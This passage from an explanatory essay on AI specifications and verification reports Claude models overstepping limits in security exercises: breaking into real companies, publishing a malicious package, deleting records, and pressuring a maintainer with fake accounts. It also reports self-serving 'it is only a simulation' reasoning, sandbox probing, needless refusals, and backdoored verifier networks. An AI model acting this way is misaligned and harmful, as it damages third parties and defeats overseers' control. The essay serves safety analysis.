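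In another experiment, the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" was used to inoculate GPT-4.1 against 90 answers that together match Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, models trained on these answers called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when a question had the same unusual formatting as the training examples. Most inoculated models rarely or never did so unless the inoculation prompt was present, which raised the rate to nearly 100%. The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" brought the persona back in up to 90% of answers from some inoculated models and in none from others. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could bring it back.

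Inoculation only partly explains these triggers, since "When roleplaying, be funny!" also raised the rate in the models without inoculation, from 31% to 69%. A different inoculation prompt, about answering as a well-known 20th-century person might, left a much narrower trigger that only close paraphrases activated. The exact wording of a single training instruction seems to matter a great deal, and nobody has a reliable way to choose it in advance.

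A model's activations are a better guide to which prompts will work as triggers than a comparison of the words alone. Kwon and colleagues compared the model's activations under each test prompt with its average activations on the inoculated training examples. In the seven-billion-parameter model, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misalignment, compared with 0.67 for a standard measure of similarity in meaning. In a second experiment, where the unwanted behaviour was writing in capital letters, the correlation was 0.90 for activations and −0.24 for similarity in meaning, so prompts closer in meaning to the training examples tended to trigger the behaviour less. The evidence is correlational, and a developer still has to come up with the prompts to compare.

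Anthropic uses inoculation when training Claude models. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in models that learned from their own outputs and reasoned in writing before answering. Dubiński and colleagues tried to reproduce each of these conditions using deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. Their inoculation prompt asked for wrong answers to trivia and honest help with everything else.

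Under that same prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to other questions 21.6% of the time after training on another model's wrong answers, and 11.6% after training on its own. Training on its own answers did not help Qwen3-32B much. Including written reasoning in the training data reduced DeepSeek-V3.1's rate to 3.1%, from 18.4% in an earlier experiment without it. The rate was 6.3% when the reasoning was removed but its empty markers were left in the data, so the reasoning itself accounts for only part of the improvement.

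System prompts can still increase misalignment in a model that was inoculated during midtraining. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes system prompts containing an invented word for a quarantined environment. Each of the related prompts it tested increased misalignment, and often did so even when ordinary synonyms replaced the invented word.

### Narrowing the trigger

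Some of the failures come from inoculating every example, because the model never sees how to behave when nobody requests the bad behaviour. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) set aside a clean 5% of the training examples, paired them with varied ordinary prompts, and repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training. They inoculated the rest as usual. In all six tests, the resulting models showed the unwanted behaviour less often than ordinarily inoculated models when prompts didn't ask for it. They still showed it more often than models trained only on clean data.

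The method depends on keeping bad answers out of the clean examples. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues let some in, the unwanted behaviour spread considerably, while mistakenly adding the inoculation prompt to good answers made little difference. Deliberate requests for the bad behaviour also still worked. Replacing half of the bad answers under the inoculation prompt with good ones reduced the behaviour by roughly half.

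Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, went further by training inoculated models to give the same answers with the inoculation prompt as without it. In three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, misalignment under that prompt fell nearly to zero, and paraphrases of the prompt also stopped triggering it. This is the best result so far, but the developers knew which trigger to train against because they had written it. A developer who trained a model on a mixture containing a few poisonous fish recipes would not know to run the same procedure on prompts about fishing trips.

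### Chunky post-training data

Incidental features of a prompt can also affect the leading commercial models, even when the training data contains no bad examples. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chunky Post-Training* that this happens because developers assemble the data for the later stages of training from separate chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour. Each chunk also has its own style, which the model can learn to use as a signal for the behaviour.

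When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and the correct answer was 13. Murray and colleagues tried many wordings of a similar sum, 20 times each.

| Question | Answers of "no" |
|---|---|
| Is 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is it correct that 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is two+5=7? | 65% |
| Will 2+5=7? | 20% |
| Is it true that 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Is (2+5)=7? | 0% |

The model can add 2 and 5, but something about the form of the question triggers a tendency to contradict the user. The researchers found no clear pattern in which forms do this.

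They searched for such failures automatically. Their program generated hundreds of prompts, scored the replies, and made new prompts from the features that had produced the worst ones. It found misplaced behaviour in every model it tested, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1, which were among the leading models of late 2025. One model wrote a program in reply to a few sentences about what to do in different kinds of weather, apparently because they repeated the word "if". In the search for needless refusals, all 75 final prompts worked on Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, compared with 1% on Claude Opus 4.5. These figures measure how well the search worked and are weak evidence of how often ordinary users meet the problem. But most of the failures persisted when the prompts were reworded, so they did not depend on exact phrasing.

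The companies don't publish their training data, so Murray and colleagues looked for causes in Tülu 3, an open model whose data anyone can inspect. It tends to write code when a request uses formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its training data, 85% of them in a single set of coding problems. In another set, many maths problems are in LaTeX, a typesetting language for formulas, and most answers use a Python algebra package that Tülu 3 can't run. Adding LaTeX to other maths problems without changing their meaning made the model use the package 50% more often. Its accuracy fell because it often made up the package's results.

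These are correlations, but one case was also tested causally. About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples correct a false premise, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. The model learned to deny true premises of the same form too, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Retraining with fewer of these examples, or with added examples that accept true premises, reduced the false denials. Larger versions of Tülu 3 also learned such cues, and later reinforcement learning strengthened some and weakened others.

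Longer contexts weaken these habits. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts greatly reduced the failures in Claude models, though some remained. Those prompts describe the intended behaviour in detail, but that can't be the only reason they help, because Tülu 3 denied true inventions less often even when the context contained ten earlier examples of the model denying things. On the inference account, those examples should have made denials more frequent, since they are evidence for a contradictory speaker. Murray and colleagues suspect that the habit is tied to short questions with nothing before them, as in training, which would make an empty context one of its cues.

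### Stating the inputs along with the behaviour

In Burton's terms, "The assistant does not give harmful advice" contains a guarantee but no assumptions. Whether a language model meets that guarantee can depend on what its users ask for, just as the detector's result in the earlier example depended on the rain. If 1% of requests ask for a Python string, GPT-4o fine-tuned on data containing 20% insecure code gives misaligned answers at most about 0.6% of the time. In a programming tool where half of requests do, the rate is about 11%.

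A list of behaviours does not fully specify a trained model. The specification also has to state the contexts in which each behaviour should hold, including the system prompt, the formats people will ask for, and the documents, tools and memory that can add text. Changing any of these changes the model's input, even if the weights and the user's question stay the same. A developer could instead require the behaviour in every possible context. That requirement is complete, but no finite set of tests can establish that a model meets it.

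Even a careful list of input features will leave out some that seem irrelevant to the people writing it. For example, a developer could reasonably require Haiku 4.5 to confirm correct sums and test this with a few hundred of them. The model could have passed if the tester happened to put brackets around each sum, but would have failed without them.

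## What happens when an unstated assumption about the environment is false?

In 2026 Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises that were meant to be isolated from the internet. It described three cases on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a fourth on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic also replayed parts of the incidents with altered inputs, which helps separate the effect of the inputs from that of the models' weights.

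All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine on a private network and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Developers use these exercises before release to measure what a model could do for an attacker, so the models ran without the filters that normally block such work. Irregular, an outside testing company, built the exercises.

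| Model | Circumstances in the exercise | What the model did outside it |
|---|---|---|
| early version of Opus 4.6 | it accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up did not work | took over a third party's machine and read one person's data |
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | the fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company | copied the real company's user data and deleted records |
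| an internal research model | the target shut down automatically after 24 hours | broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped when it recognised the company |
| Mythos 5 | a plausible solution ran through a public software registry | published a malicious package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database |

The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and nobody stopped them. Anthropic found the first three incidents in July by searching 141,006 old runs, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment. The search missed some runs with internet access. Anthropic discovered these in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and found the fourth incident among them. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

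### What everybody took for granted

All the prompts stated that Claude had no internet access. This was false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and neither company knew. The statement was there only to inform the model. No one had made isolation from the internet a condition to check before each run, although the case for running the models without filters depended on it. In Burton's notation, it belonged in $A$.

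The false sentence also gave the models some reason to treat any website they could reach as part of the exercise. Anthropic acknowledged in July that Claude might have acted differently when it encountered real systems if it had been told in the prompt that it had internet access.

The prompts did not state which systems were in scope. On a sealed network this hardly matters, because everything the model can reach belongs to the exercise. The omission became dangerous only because the statement about the internet was wrong, so a reviewer who checked the scope and that statement separately could have judged the missing scope harmless.

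Some assumptions were about the exercise itself: that the target would stay reachable, that a model could give up if it didn't, and that no real company resembled the fictional one. Another was that a model would behave much as it did in solvable exercises when a security exercise had mixed signs of simulation and reality and no intended solution within its bounds. Anyone who relied on Anthropic's earlier tests was assuming this, because those tests had never included such an exercise.

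### The same weights with a different input

Anthropic used resampling to find out which of these things mattered. Its researchers cut a transcript off at a chosen point, edited what the model had just read, and had the model continue many times. The weights are the same in every continuation, so a difference in behaviour between the edited and unedited versions comes from the edit.

They applied this to Opus 4.7 around its attack on the real company.

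| Edit to the transcript | Continuations with action against the real company |
|---|---|
| none | 69% |
| a registration record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| a notice on the company's system that access is not permitted | 23% |
| a forceful note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

With the notice, nearly all of the remaining actions only read pages or data. Evidence that the company was real made no difference because Opus 4.7 had already written in its reasoning that the company was real. When the researchers interrupted it to ask whether it was authorised to access the system, it said yes 75% of the time. It seems to have assumed that the company was taking part in the exercise, and a list of permitted systems would have contradicted that assumption.

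The weights contributed too, since Opus 4.7's reasoning questioned ownership or permission unprompted in only 1.5% of the reruns. But when the researchers asked who had given permission and whether that permission covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not.

Mythos 5 reacted differently to added signs of the real internet. When it was about to commit to publishing the package, the share of continuations in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88% with these signs, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous line stating that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of continuations.

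Reminders about scope worked on Mythos 5 but wore off quickly. When a message restricting it to the systems named in its task was the last thing it had read, it stopped 90% of the time. The rate fell to 55% after one turn of the model's own activity and 40% after three. The model's input also includes the record it wrote of its recent actions, and Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum in which this record outweighs the instruction.

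The opposite experiment keeps the input fixed and changes the weights. Anthropic gave several models the Mythos 5 transcript up to the moment of commitment and sampled one more turn. Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% and Opus 5 always. But on the internal research model's transcript, at the point where the attacks on unrelated systems began, Opus 5 almost never held back, while Mythos 5 held back about 38% of the time. The ranking of the models depends on the input, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of an incident was due to the weights. Each test also continues another model's actions for a single turn, which may not resemble what the newer model would have done by itself.

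### Misinformed or misaligned?

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and its exercise. On this reading, the models did what the exercise asked while "arguably reasonably" holding a false belief that the prompt had given them. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still identified an operational failure but added two alignment failures. The September report calls these biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even when this could cause harm.

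In its July report, Anthropic inferred what Claude believed from what Claude wrote about its beliefs. The company now thinks it should not have made such strong claims on that evidence.

One of the new findings is weaker evidence of biased reasoning than it appears. Separate copies of Mythos 5 looked at each tool result from the incident on its own and judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly identified such signs at only about 1% of its actions. But the separate copies had not read the prompt's claim that there was no internet, and a careful reader who trusted that claim would also have judged fewer results to be signs of a real system.

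The change in the model's answers over time is harder to excuse. Suppose the prompt makes a reader 99% sure of being in a simulation, and the reader then sees a sign that is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The probability that the internet is real rises from 1% to 2%, so dismissing that one sign is reasonable. After ten independent signs of the same strength, the probability is 91%. Mythos 5 instead became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. When researchers paused the transcript and asked about this, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers soon after it had committed to the plan, about 15% by its 250th action, and close to zero around the time it published the package, some 1,400 actions into the run.

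It is unclear whether the model was also misrepresenting what it had worked out internally. Anthropic's tools for translating activations into text found signs that the model considered the environment real at 19% of the actions where its written reasoning called the environment simulated. These tools can produce made-up explanations, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive.

The two readings partly agree. In the September report, Anthropic still holds that the incidents would not have occurred in a properly isolated environment, but it no longer thinks the false statement alone explains the behaviour well enough.

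### Replicating the behaviour

Seven runs are too few to show how often a model would behave like this, so Anthropic built a simulated version. An automated auditor created a misconfigured capture-the-flag exercise on an imitation internet, where the only solution was outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving a person, in 82% of runs. The rate was 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

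The absolute rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour. Nobody knows how often ordinary use involves an impossible task with unclear permissions. The newer models also took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so a model that would avoid such actions on the real internet could still score badly.

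Anthropic presents the newer models as an improvement, and they did score lower than Mythos 5, but Opus 4.6 (21%) and Opus 4.7 (22%) scored lower still. Opus 4.7 and an early version of Opus 4.6 were nonetheless responsible for two of the real incidents, so a low rate in this simulation is not much reassurance. The trend was clearer in another set of simulated tasks, which a model could finish only by probing or breaking out of its test environment. Mythos 5 attempted this in 59% of its runs, compared with 15% for Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1. Sonnet 4.6, an older model, had a higher rate than Mythos 5, at 70%.

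### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic searched its training records and found no single root cause. Mild biased reasoning, such as arguing that a forbidden shortcut was technically allowed, appeared in about 2% to 4% of the training episodes it checked. The rate did not rise as reinforcement learning went on, so the rewards did not seem to reinforce this reasoning consistently.

A rarer pattern more closely resembles the incidents. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour, such as paying with a colleague's credit card, on the grounds that a website or application was only simulated. The websites really were simulated, and Anthropic suspects that so much practice in simulations biases its models towards concluding that they are in one. If every training environment is a simulation, the rules "conclude that this is a simulation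 when the evidence supports it" and "always conclude that this is a simulation" give the same answer every time.

The best candidate for a specific cause is Anthropic's decision to leave out training exercises that made a task impossible and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early versions of these exercises and another without them. Training for the second version also penalised unnecessary questions to the user. Employees found the second version much more usable, and its slightly worse alignment scores were within the usual variation between runs, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now calls removing the exercises a mistake that "likely did contribute" to the model's unusual misalignment.

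To test this, Anthropic resumed training from a mid-training checkpoint with a broader set of such exercises. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. This supports the general idea, but the broader set is not the one that Anthropic removed. Biased reasoning alone also can't explain why Mythos 5 did far more harm in the simulated exercise than several older models, because those models averaged between 4.5 and 5.9 on a related test.

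Most of this analysis comes from Anthropic, which trained the models. By September it had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts and allows employees to share confidential information. According to The Decoder, METR wants such investigations to establish what motives drove the behaviour and how training and deployment conditions produced those motives. METR does not appear to have published findings on the incidents by early December 2026. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a separate, lighter assessment based only on that risk report.

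### What a checked assumption would have prevented

Requiring in writing that no machine in the exercise have a route to the internet, and testing every route before each run, would probably have prevented all four break-ins. This would have worked regardless of the models' weights, because the models could not have reached the companies.

A written scope gives less protection, because it works only if the model follows it. It might well have stopped Opus 4.7, which responded strongly to signs that it lacked permission. It is less likely to stop Mythos 5, because the simulated exercise did state a scope and reminders lost much of their effect within three turns.

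A tested way to give up would have helped in some cases. When Anthropic added an instruction allowing the internal research model to end a broken exercise without penalty, the model ended the exercise in every continuation within four turns of finding that its target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task eight times.

None of these measures would have changed the weights, and Mythos 5 overstepped in a separate incident that didn't involve the false statement about the network. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, had deliberately given the model internet access for its own security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a software project and used fake accounts to pressure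 its maintainer.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this case in a simulation. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relies on during a long task, inserting up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With more of these edits, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all 16, it attacked in every sample. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

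## What does meeting a specification leave unproved?

For some small networks, engineers can prove that the network obeys a rule on every input the rule covers. This is formal verification. The usual statement is that whenever an input lies in a set $X$, the output lies in a set $Y$:

$$\forall x \in X:\; h_w(x) \in Y$$

This is Burton's contract again, with $X$ as the assumptions and $Y$ as the guarantee. $X$ usually contains far too many inputs to test one by one.

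Many verifiers handle networks built from ReLUs, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Suppose a network computes $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and the property to prove is that $y$ never exceeds 1 when $x$ is between −1 and 1. Each term is at most 1, so adding the two bounds gives $y \le 2$, which is too loose to prove the property. The verifier then splits the problem at zero. When $x \ge 0$, $y = x$, and when $x \le 0$, $y = -x$. In both cases $y$ is at most 1, so the property holds.

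A network with 300 ReLUs has up to $2^{300}$ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced one of the first verifiers to cope with networks of that size, proves that the general verification problem is NP-complete, so the work can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Its algorithm splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases only after repeated attempts to avoid doing so. Splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

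### One property of ACAS Xu

The test case for Reluplex was ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers first computed the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. They then trained 45 small networks to imitate the table, which together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers and returns a score for each of five advisories: strong left, weak left, strong right, weak right and "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. The system gives the advisory with the lowest score.

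Property 3 concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching. Its set $X$ is a box:

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| direction of the intruder | within 0.06 radians (3.4°) of straight ahead |
| intruder's heading relative to one's own | at least 3.10 radians (exactly opposite is 3.14) |
| own speed | at least 980 feet per second |
| intruder's speed | at least 960 feet per second |

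$Y$ is the set of outputs in which "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. Reluplex proved the property for all 42 applicable networks in just under eight hours of computing.

Satisfying property 3 establishes little about whether the system prevents collisions. The aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet apart they meet in at most 0.93 seconds. The strongest advisory is a turn of 3 degrees per second, which moves an aircraft flying at 980 feet per second about 22 feet sideways in that time. A near mid-air collision means passing within 500 feet horizontally at the same altitude. If the two aircraft are level, property 3 applies only when it is too late for a turn to prevent a near mid-air collision. The property is a reasonable check that the network has learned something sensible, but a system that satisfies it could still let aircraft collide.

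Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, showed that the neural networks in a collision-avoidance system for aircraft could allow collisions. They analysed the networks together with the motion of the aircraft, working backwards from collisions to see whether any normal starting position led to one. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory instantly and an intruder that flies straight. Their method usually found a collision in under a minute. In one case the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In another, the advice switched from weak left to strong right seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder wrapped round from −180° to 180°. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump in the input was the cause.

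Bak and Tran's favourable assumptions make the collisions more convincing, since a real intruder can fly straight, but the same assumptions weaken a proof of safety. They proved that a version of the system that rounds its inputs is safe if its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but that proof is little evidence of safety when the intruder turns.

### What the proof takes for granted

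The proof of property 3 assumes that the five inputs are accurate. If the intruder is 1,790 feet away but the sensor reports 1,850, the input falls outside $X$ and the proof doesn't cover the network's response. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) describe this as part of an "embedding gap" between the quantities a network handles and the problem its users care about.

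People also choose $X$. The proof of property 3 doesn't cover an intruder at 1,400 feet, or one at 1,700 feet and five degrees off to the side. Other properties cover other boxes, but somebody has to think of each one.

$Y$ can be too weak or too strong. Property 3 is too weak because it rules out only one of five advisories. A system that alternated between strong left and strong right every second would satisfy it while flying almost straight ahead. Property 2 was too strong. It required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower, and Reluplex found violations in 35 networks. The researchers later decided that the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory. The verifier had correctly found the violations, but only people who knew what the system was for could decide that the property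 was wrong and not the networks.

Most proofs assume that the network computes with exact real numbers, but computers round their results. In single precision, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ comes out as 0, while $2^{24} - 2^{24} + 1$ comes out as 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used this to build networks with backdoors that respond to the order or precision of the arithmetic instead of to the input. The network that the verifier analyses is harmless, but the same weights misbehave on a particular kind of machine. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

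The problem looks much smaller when there is no attacker. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studied a program that certifies that no small change to an image will alter its label. On three ordinarily trained models, a search at the usual size of change found no test image with a false certificate. Murray then added a huge constant to one layer of a digit classifier and cancelled it in the next. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but it made the rounding errors about a million times larger. The program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and for 24 of them Murray found a permitted change that altered the label. Murray's own certifier adds a bound on the rounding error and rejects all 24 false certificates.

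### Why perception resists a formula

ACAS Xu is an unusually easy case because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can define "straight ahead" as a range of numbers. A camera supplies millions of pixel values, and nobody knows how to specify which combinations of them show a pedestrian. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) writes that if someone could specify when a picture shows a dog, they would probably not need the network.

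Researchers therefore verify something else, usually local robustness. They take a reference image $x$ and prove that every image within a small distance $\varepsilon$ gets the same label:

$$\forall x':\; \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{label}(x') = \mathrm{label}(x)$$

The distance here is the largest change to any one pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The formula contains no term for pedestrians. A network that labels every image "pedestrian" satisfies it, so the value of the result depends on the reference label and on the judgement that such small changes don't matter.

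Another method replaces the camera with a second network. In one benchmark for an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway, this network generates the controller's input image from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that stand for everything else in the scene. The verifier then handles four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. But the proof covers only images the second network can generate, and whether those include rain on the lens depends on that network's training data.

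### Specifications mined from images and from the network

If no formula is available, the training images might serve as the specification, with a verified region around each one. This is a formal version of the idea that training data are requirements. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2023) found that such regions covered 0% of the unseen test images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

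One of their examples shows why. The training image closest to a test image of a 1 is 0.53 away, but the network classifies an altered version of that training image, only 0.2 away from it, as an 8. The verified region around the training image has to stop before that altered version, so it cannot reach the test image. Different images of the same digit were always much further apart than 0.05, the largest distance used in the 2021 verification competition. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) calls data used this way an "extremely overfitted" specification.

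Geng and colleagues took their specifications from the network's internal activity instead. They ran all the training images of a digit through the network and recorded which ReLUs were active. If a ReLU was active for at least a share $\delta$ of the images, or inactive for at least that share, they added its state to the digit's pattern. An input follows the pattern if it puts all the listed ReLUs in the listed states. A lower $\delta$ lets more ReLUs into the pattern and makes it harder to follow. For the digit 1:

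| $\delta$ | Test images of a 1 that follow the pattern (of 1,135) | Test images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

With $\delta = 0.99$, a verifier proved that the network gives the label 1 to every possible input that follows the pattern. That pattern covers 84% of the test images of a 1, the headline figure. The patterns for other digits cover between 71% and 82%. With $\delta = 1$, the pattern covers 99% of the 1s, but *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* reports that some misclassified images also follow it, so the property fails. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, no pattern with $\delta = 1$ existed.

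Covering 84% instead of 0% is a large improvement, but the proof now shows only that the network answers "1" whenever its hidden units are in a certain state. It doesn't show that an image producing that state shows a 1. The evidence for that comes from labelled test images. In the melanoma detector that reacted to surgeons' ink, units that respond to ink could end up in the mined pattern for melanoma if ink was common in its melanoma images. A verifier could then correctly prove that everything following the pattern gets the label "melanoma", even if the pattern partly reflects ink.

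A specification taken from the model can still expose inconsistency. Geng and colleagues proved that no input can follow the patterns of two digits at once when $\delta = 0.99$, but found that inputs can when $\delta = 1$. Such a specification can't show that a consistent network has learned the wrong thing, because the specification and the behaviour it is used to check come from the same weights. Retraining the network would also change the pattern.

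Taking a specification from an outside source, when one exists, avoids this circularity. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) derives properties from the conventional algorithms a network is meant to replace, such as those that manage computer systems. Experts can check these properties, which apply to more than one network, but perception has no conventional algorithm to derive them from.

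### Tools and standards by 2026

The yearly competition for verifiers gives a fair idea of what the tools can handle. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, seven tools competed on 25 sets of problems. These still included an ACAS Xu network with 13,000 parameters. They also included an image classifier with 138 million, although some of its problems allowed a change to only a single pixel. The set for vision transformers, which share their basic architecture with language models, used two networks with under 80,000 parameters each. Their designers had shrunk them to make verification feasible, and the networks classified only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

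The organisers don't generally know the right answers in advance. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce an input that demonstrates it. If every tool wrongly reported that a property holds, they would normally all score points.

The standards have improved more than the size limits suggest. The first version of VNN-LIB, the language in which people write properties for these tools, had no precise definition, and different tools accepted incompatible variants. Users also could not state whether a proof should concern real numbers or 32-bit numbers. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) fixed both problems and checked the new definition with a proof assistant. Version 2.0 also lets properties refer to hidden units, which is necessary for describing activation patterns. But the properties apply to networks stored in the ONNX format, which has no formal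 definition. Its documentation describes convolution, one of the most common operations in image networks, in a single sentence. A working group has been preparing a precise version for safety-related systems since 2024, but had not announced a release date when Roy and colleagues wrote.

A collision-avoidance design now matches a complete specification. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) worked with two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS Xu. They treated the original lookup table as the specification and compared the network with it at every entry. The network matches at least 97% of entries, and a small extra table stores the correct advice for the rest. The combined system always agrees with the full table and uses far less memory, almost a thousand times less for horizontal advice.

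A neural network is unlikely to meet its specification more closely than this, so the remaining gaps are informative. The comparison covers only the points on the table's grid, and a real encounter will nearly always fall between them. In the horizontal system, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. The comparison also doesn't test the mathematical model of aircraft motion that produced the table.

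### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed a much more ambitious version of this approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They want AI systems, including very capable ones, to come with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model. One form of the guarantee is

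$$P_W(\varphi \mid \pi) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

where $\pi$ is the system's way of acting, $W$ the world model, $\varphi$ the specification and $\varepsilon$ the risk that people are willing to accept. The programme improves on property 3 in an important way, because it concerns consequences instead of single outputs. A proof of this kind about ACAS Xu would have had to deal with the collisions that Bak and Tran found.

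Unwritten assumptions can enter through the world model, the specification or the verifier. The world model may leave something out, as Anthropic's security exercises left out a route to the internet. With such a model, one could have proved that nothing the AI did would reach a real company. In the specification, "harm" is harder to define than "pedestrian", and neither has a formula over states of the world. The verifier depends on the machine computing what the mathematics describes.

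Andrew Dickson made the best-known case against the programme in the LessWrong essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, so a guarantee about the world is only as strong as the model connecting those symbols to the world. For the threats that worry people most, such as engineered diseases or manipulation, a good enough model would have to include human bodies and societies in detail, and nobody can measure the starting conditions that precisely. Physical systems also wear out and people tamper with them, so a guarantee would need constant inspection to stay valid.

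Supporters accept that the guarantee is relative to the world model and regard this as an advantage. Every safety argument relies on assumptions about the world, and a written model at least gives reviewers something to criticise. They also reply that the model can be cautious rather than exact, allowing for a range of possible behaviour wherever knowledge is poor, and that a system can fall back on a simple safe controller when observations contradict the model.

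The reply about caution works only up to a point. Bak and Tran note that no collision-avoidance system can be safe against a faster intruder that is trying to hit the aircraft. A world model that allows for such an intruder is cautious, but it makes the guarantee impossible. Somebody has to assume there won't be one, and the proof can't support that assumption. The supporters' stronger point is that the assumption would then be in writing. This helps only with assumptions people know they are making, and the trouble in Anthropic's exercises came from ones nobody had thought of.

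The work needed to produce a formal proof has changed since 2024. Murray used Claude Code and ChatGPT to write the machine-checked proofs behind the new certifier, and personally audited the definitions, the axioms and the statements of the main theorems. A proof assistant can check the steps between them, even when an AI wrote those steps. This weakens the objection that formal proofs take too much expert labour. People still have to decide whether the theorem states the property they need. In Murray's case, the proof also doesn't cover the program that actually issues the certificates, which is ordinary Python code.

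The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has backed the wider idea with a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI. The clearest successes are still small systems with physical inputs, and nobody appears to have produced all three parts for a general-purpose assistant.

### Specifications in plain language

Developers mostly write specifications for language models in ordinary prose. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document on how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it a "formal framework", but it contains nothing a verifier could check. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company did want an earlier version to cover every reason for which a model should refuse a request.

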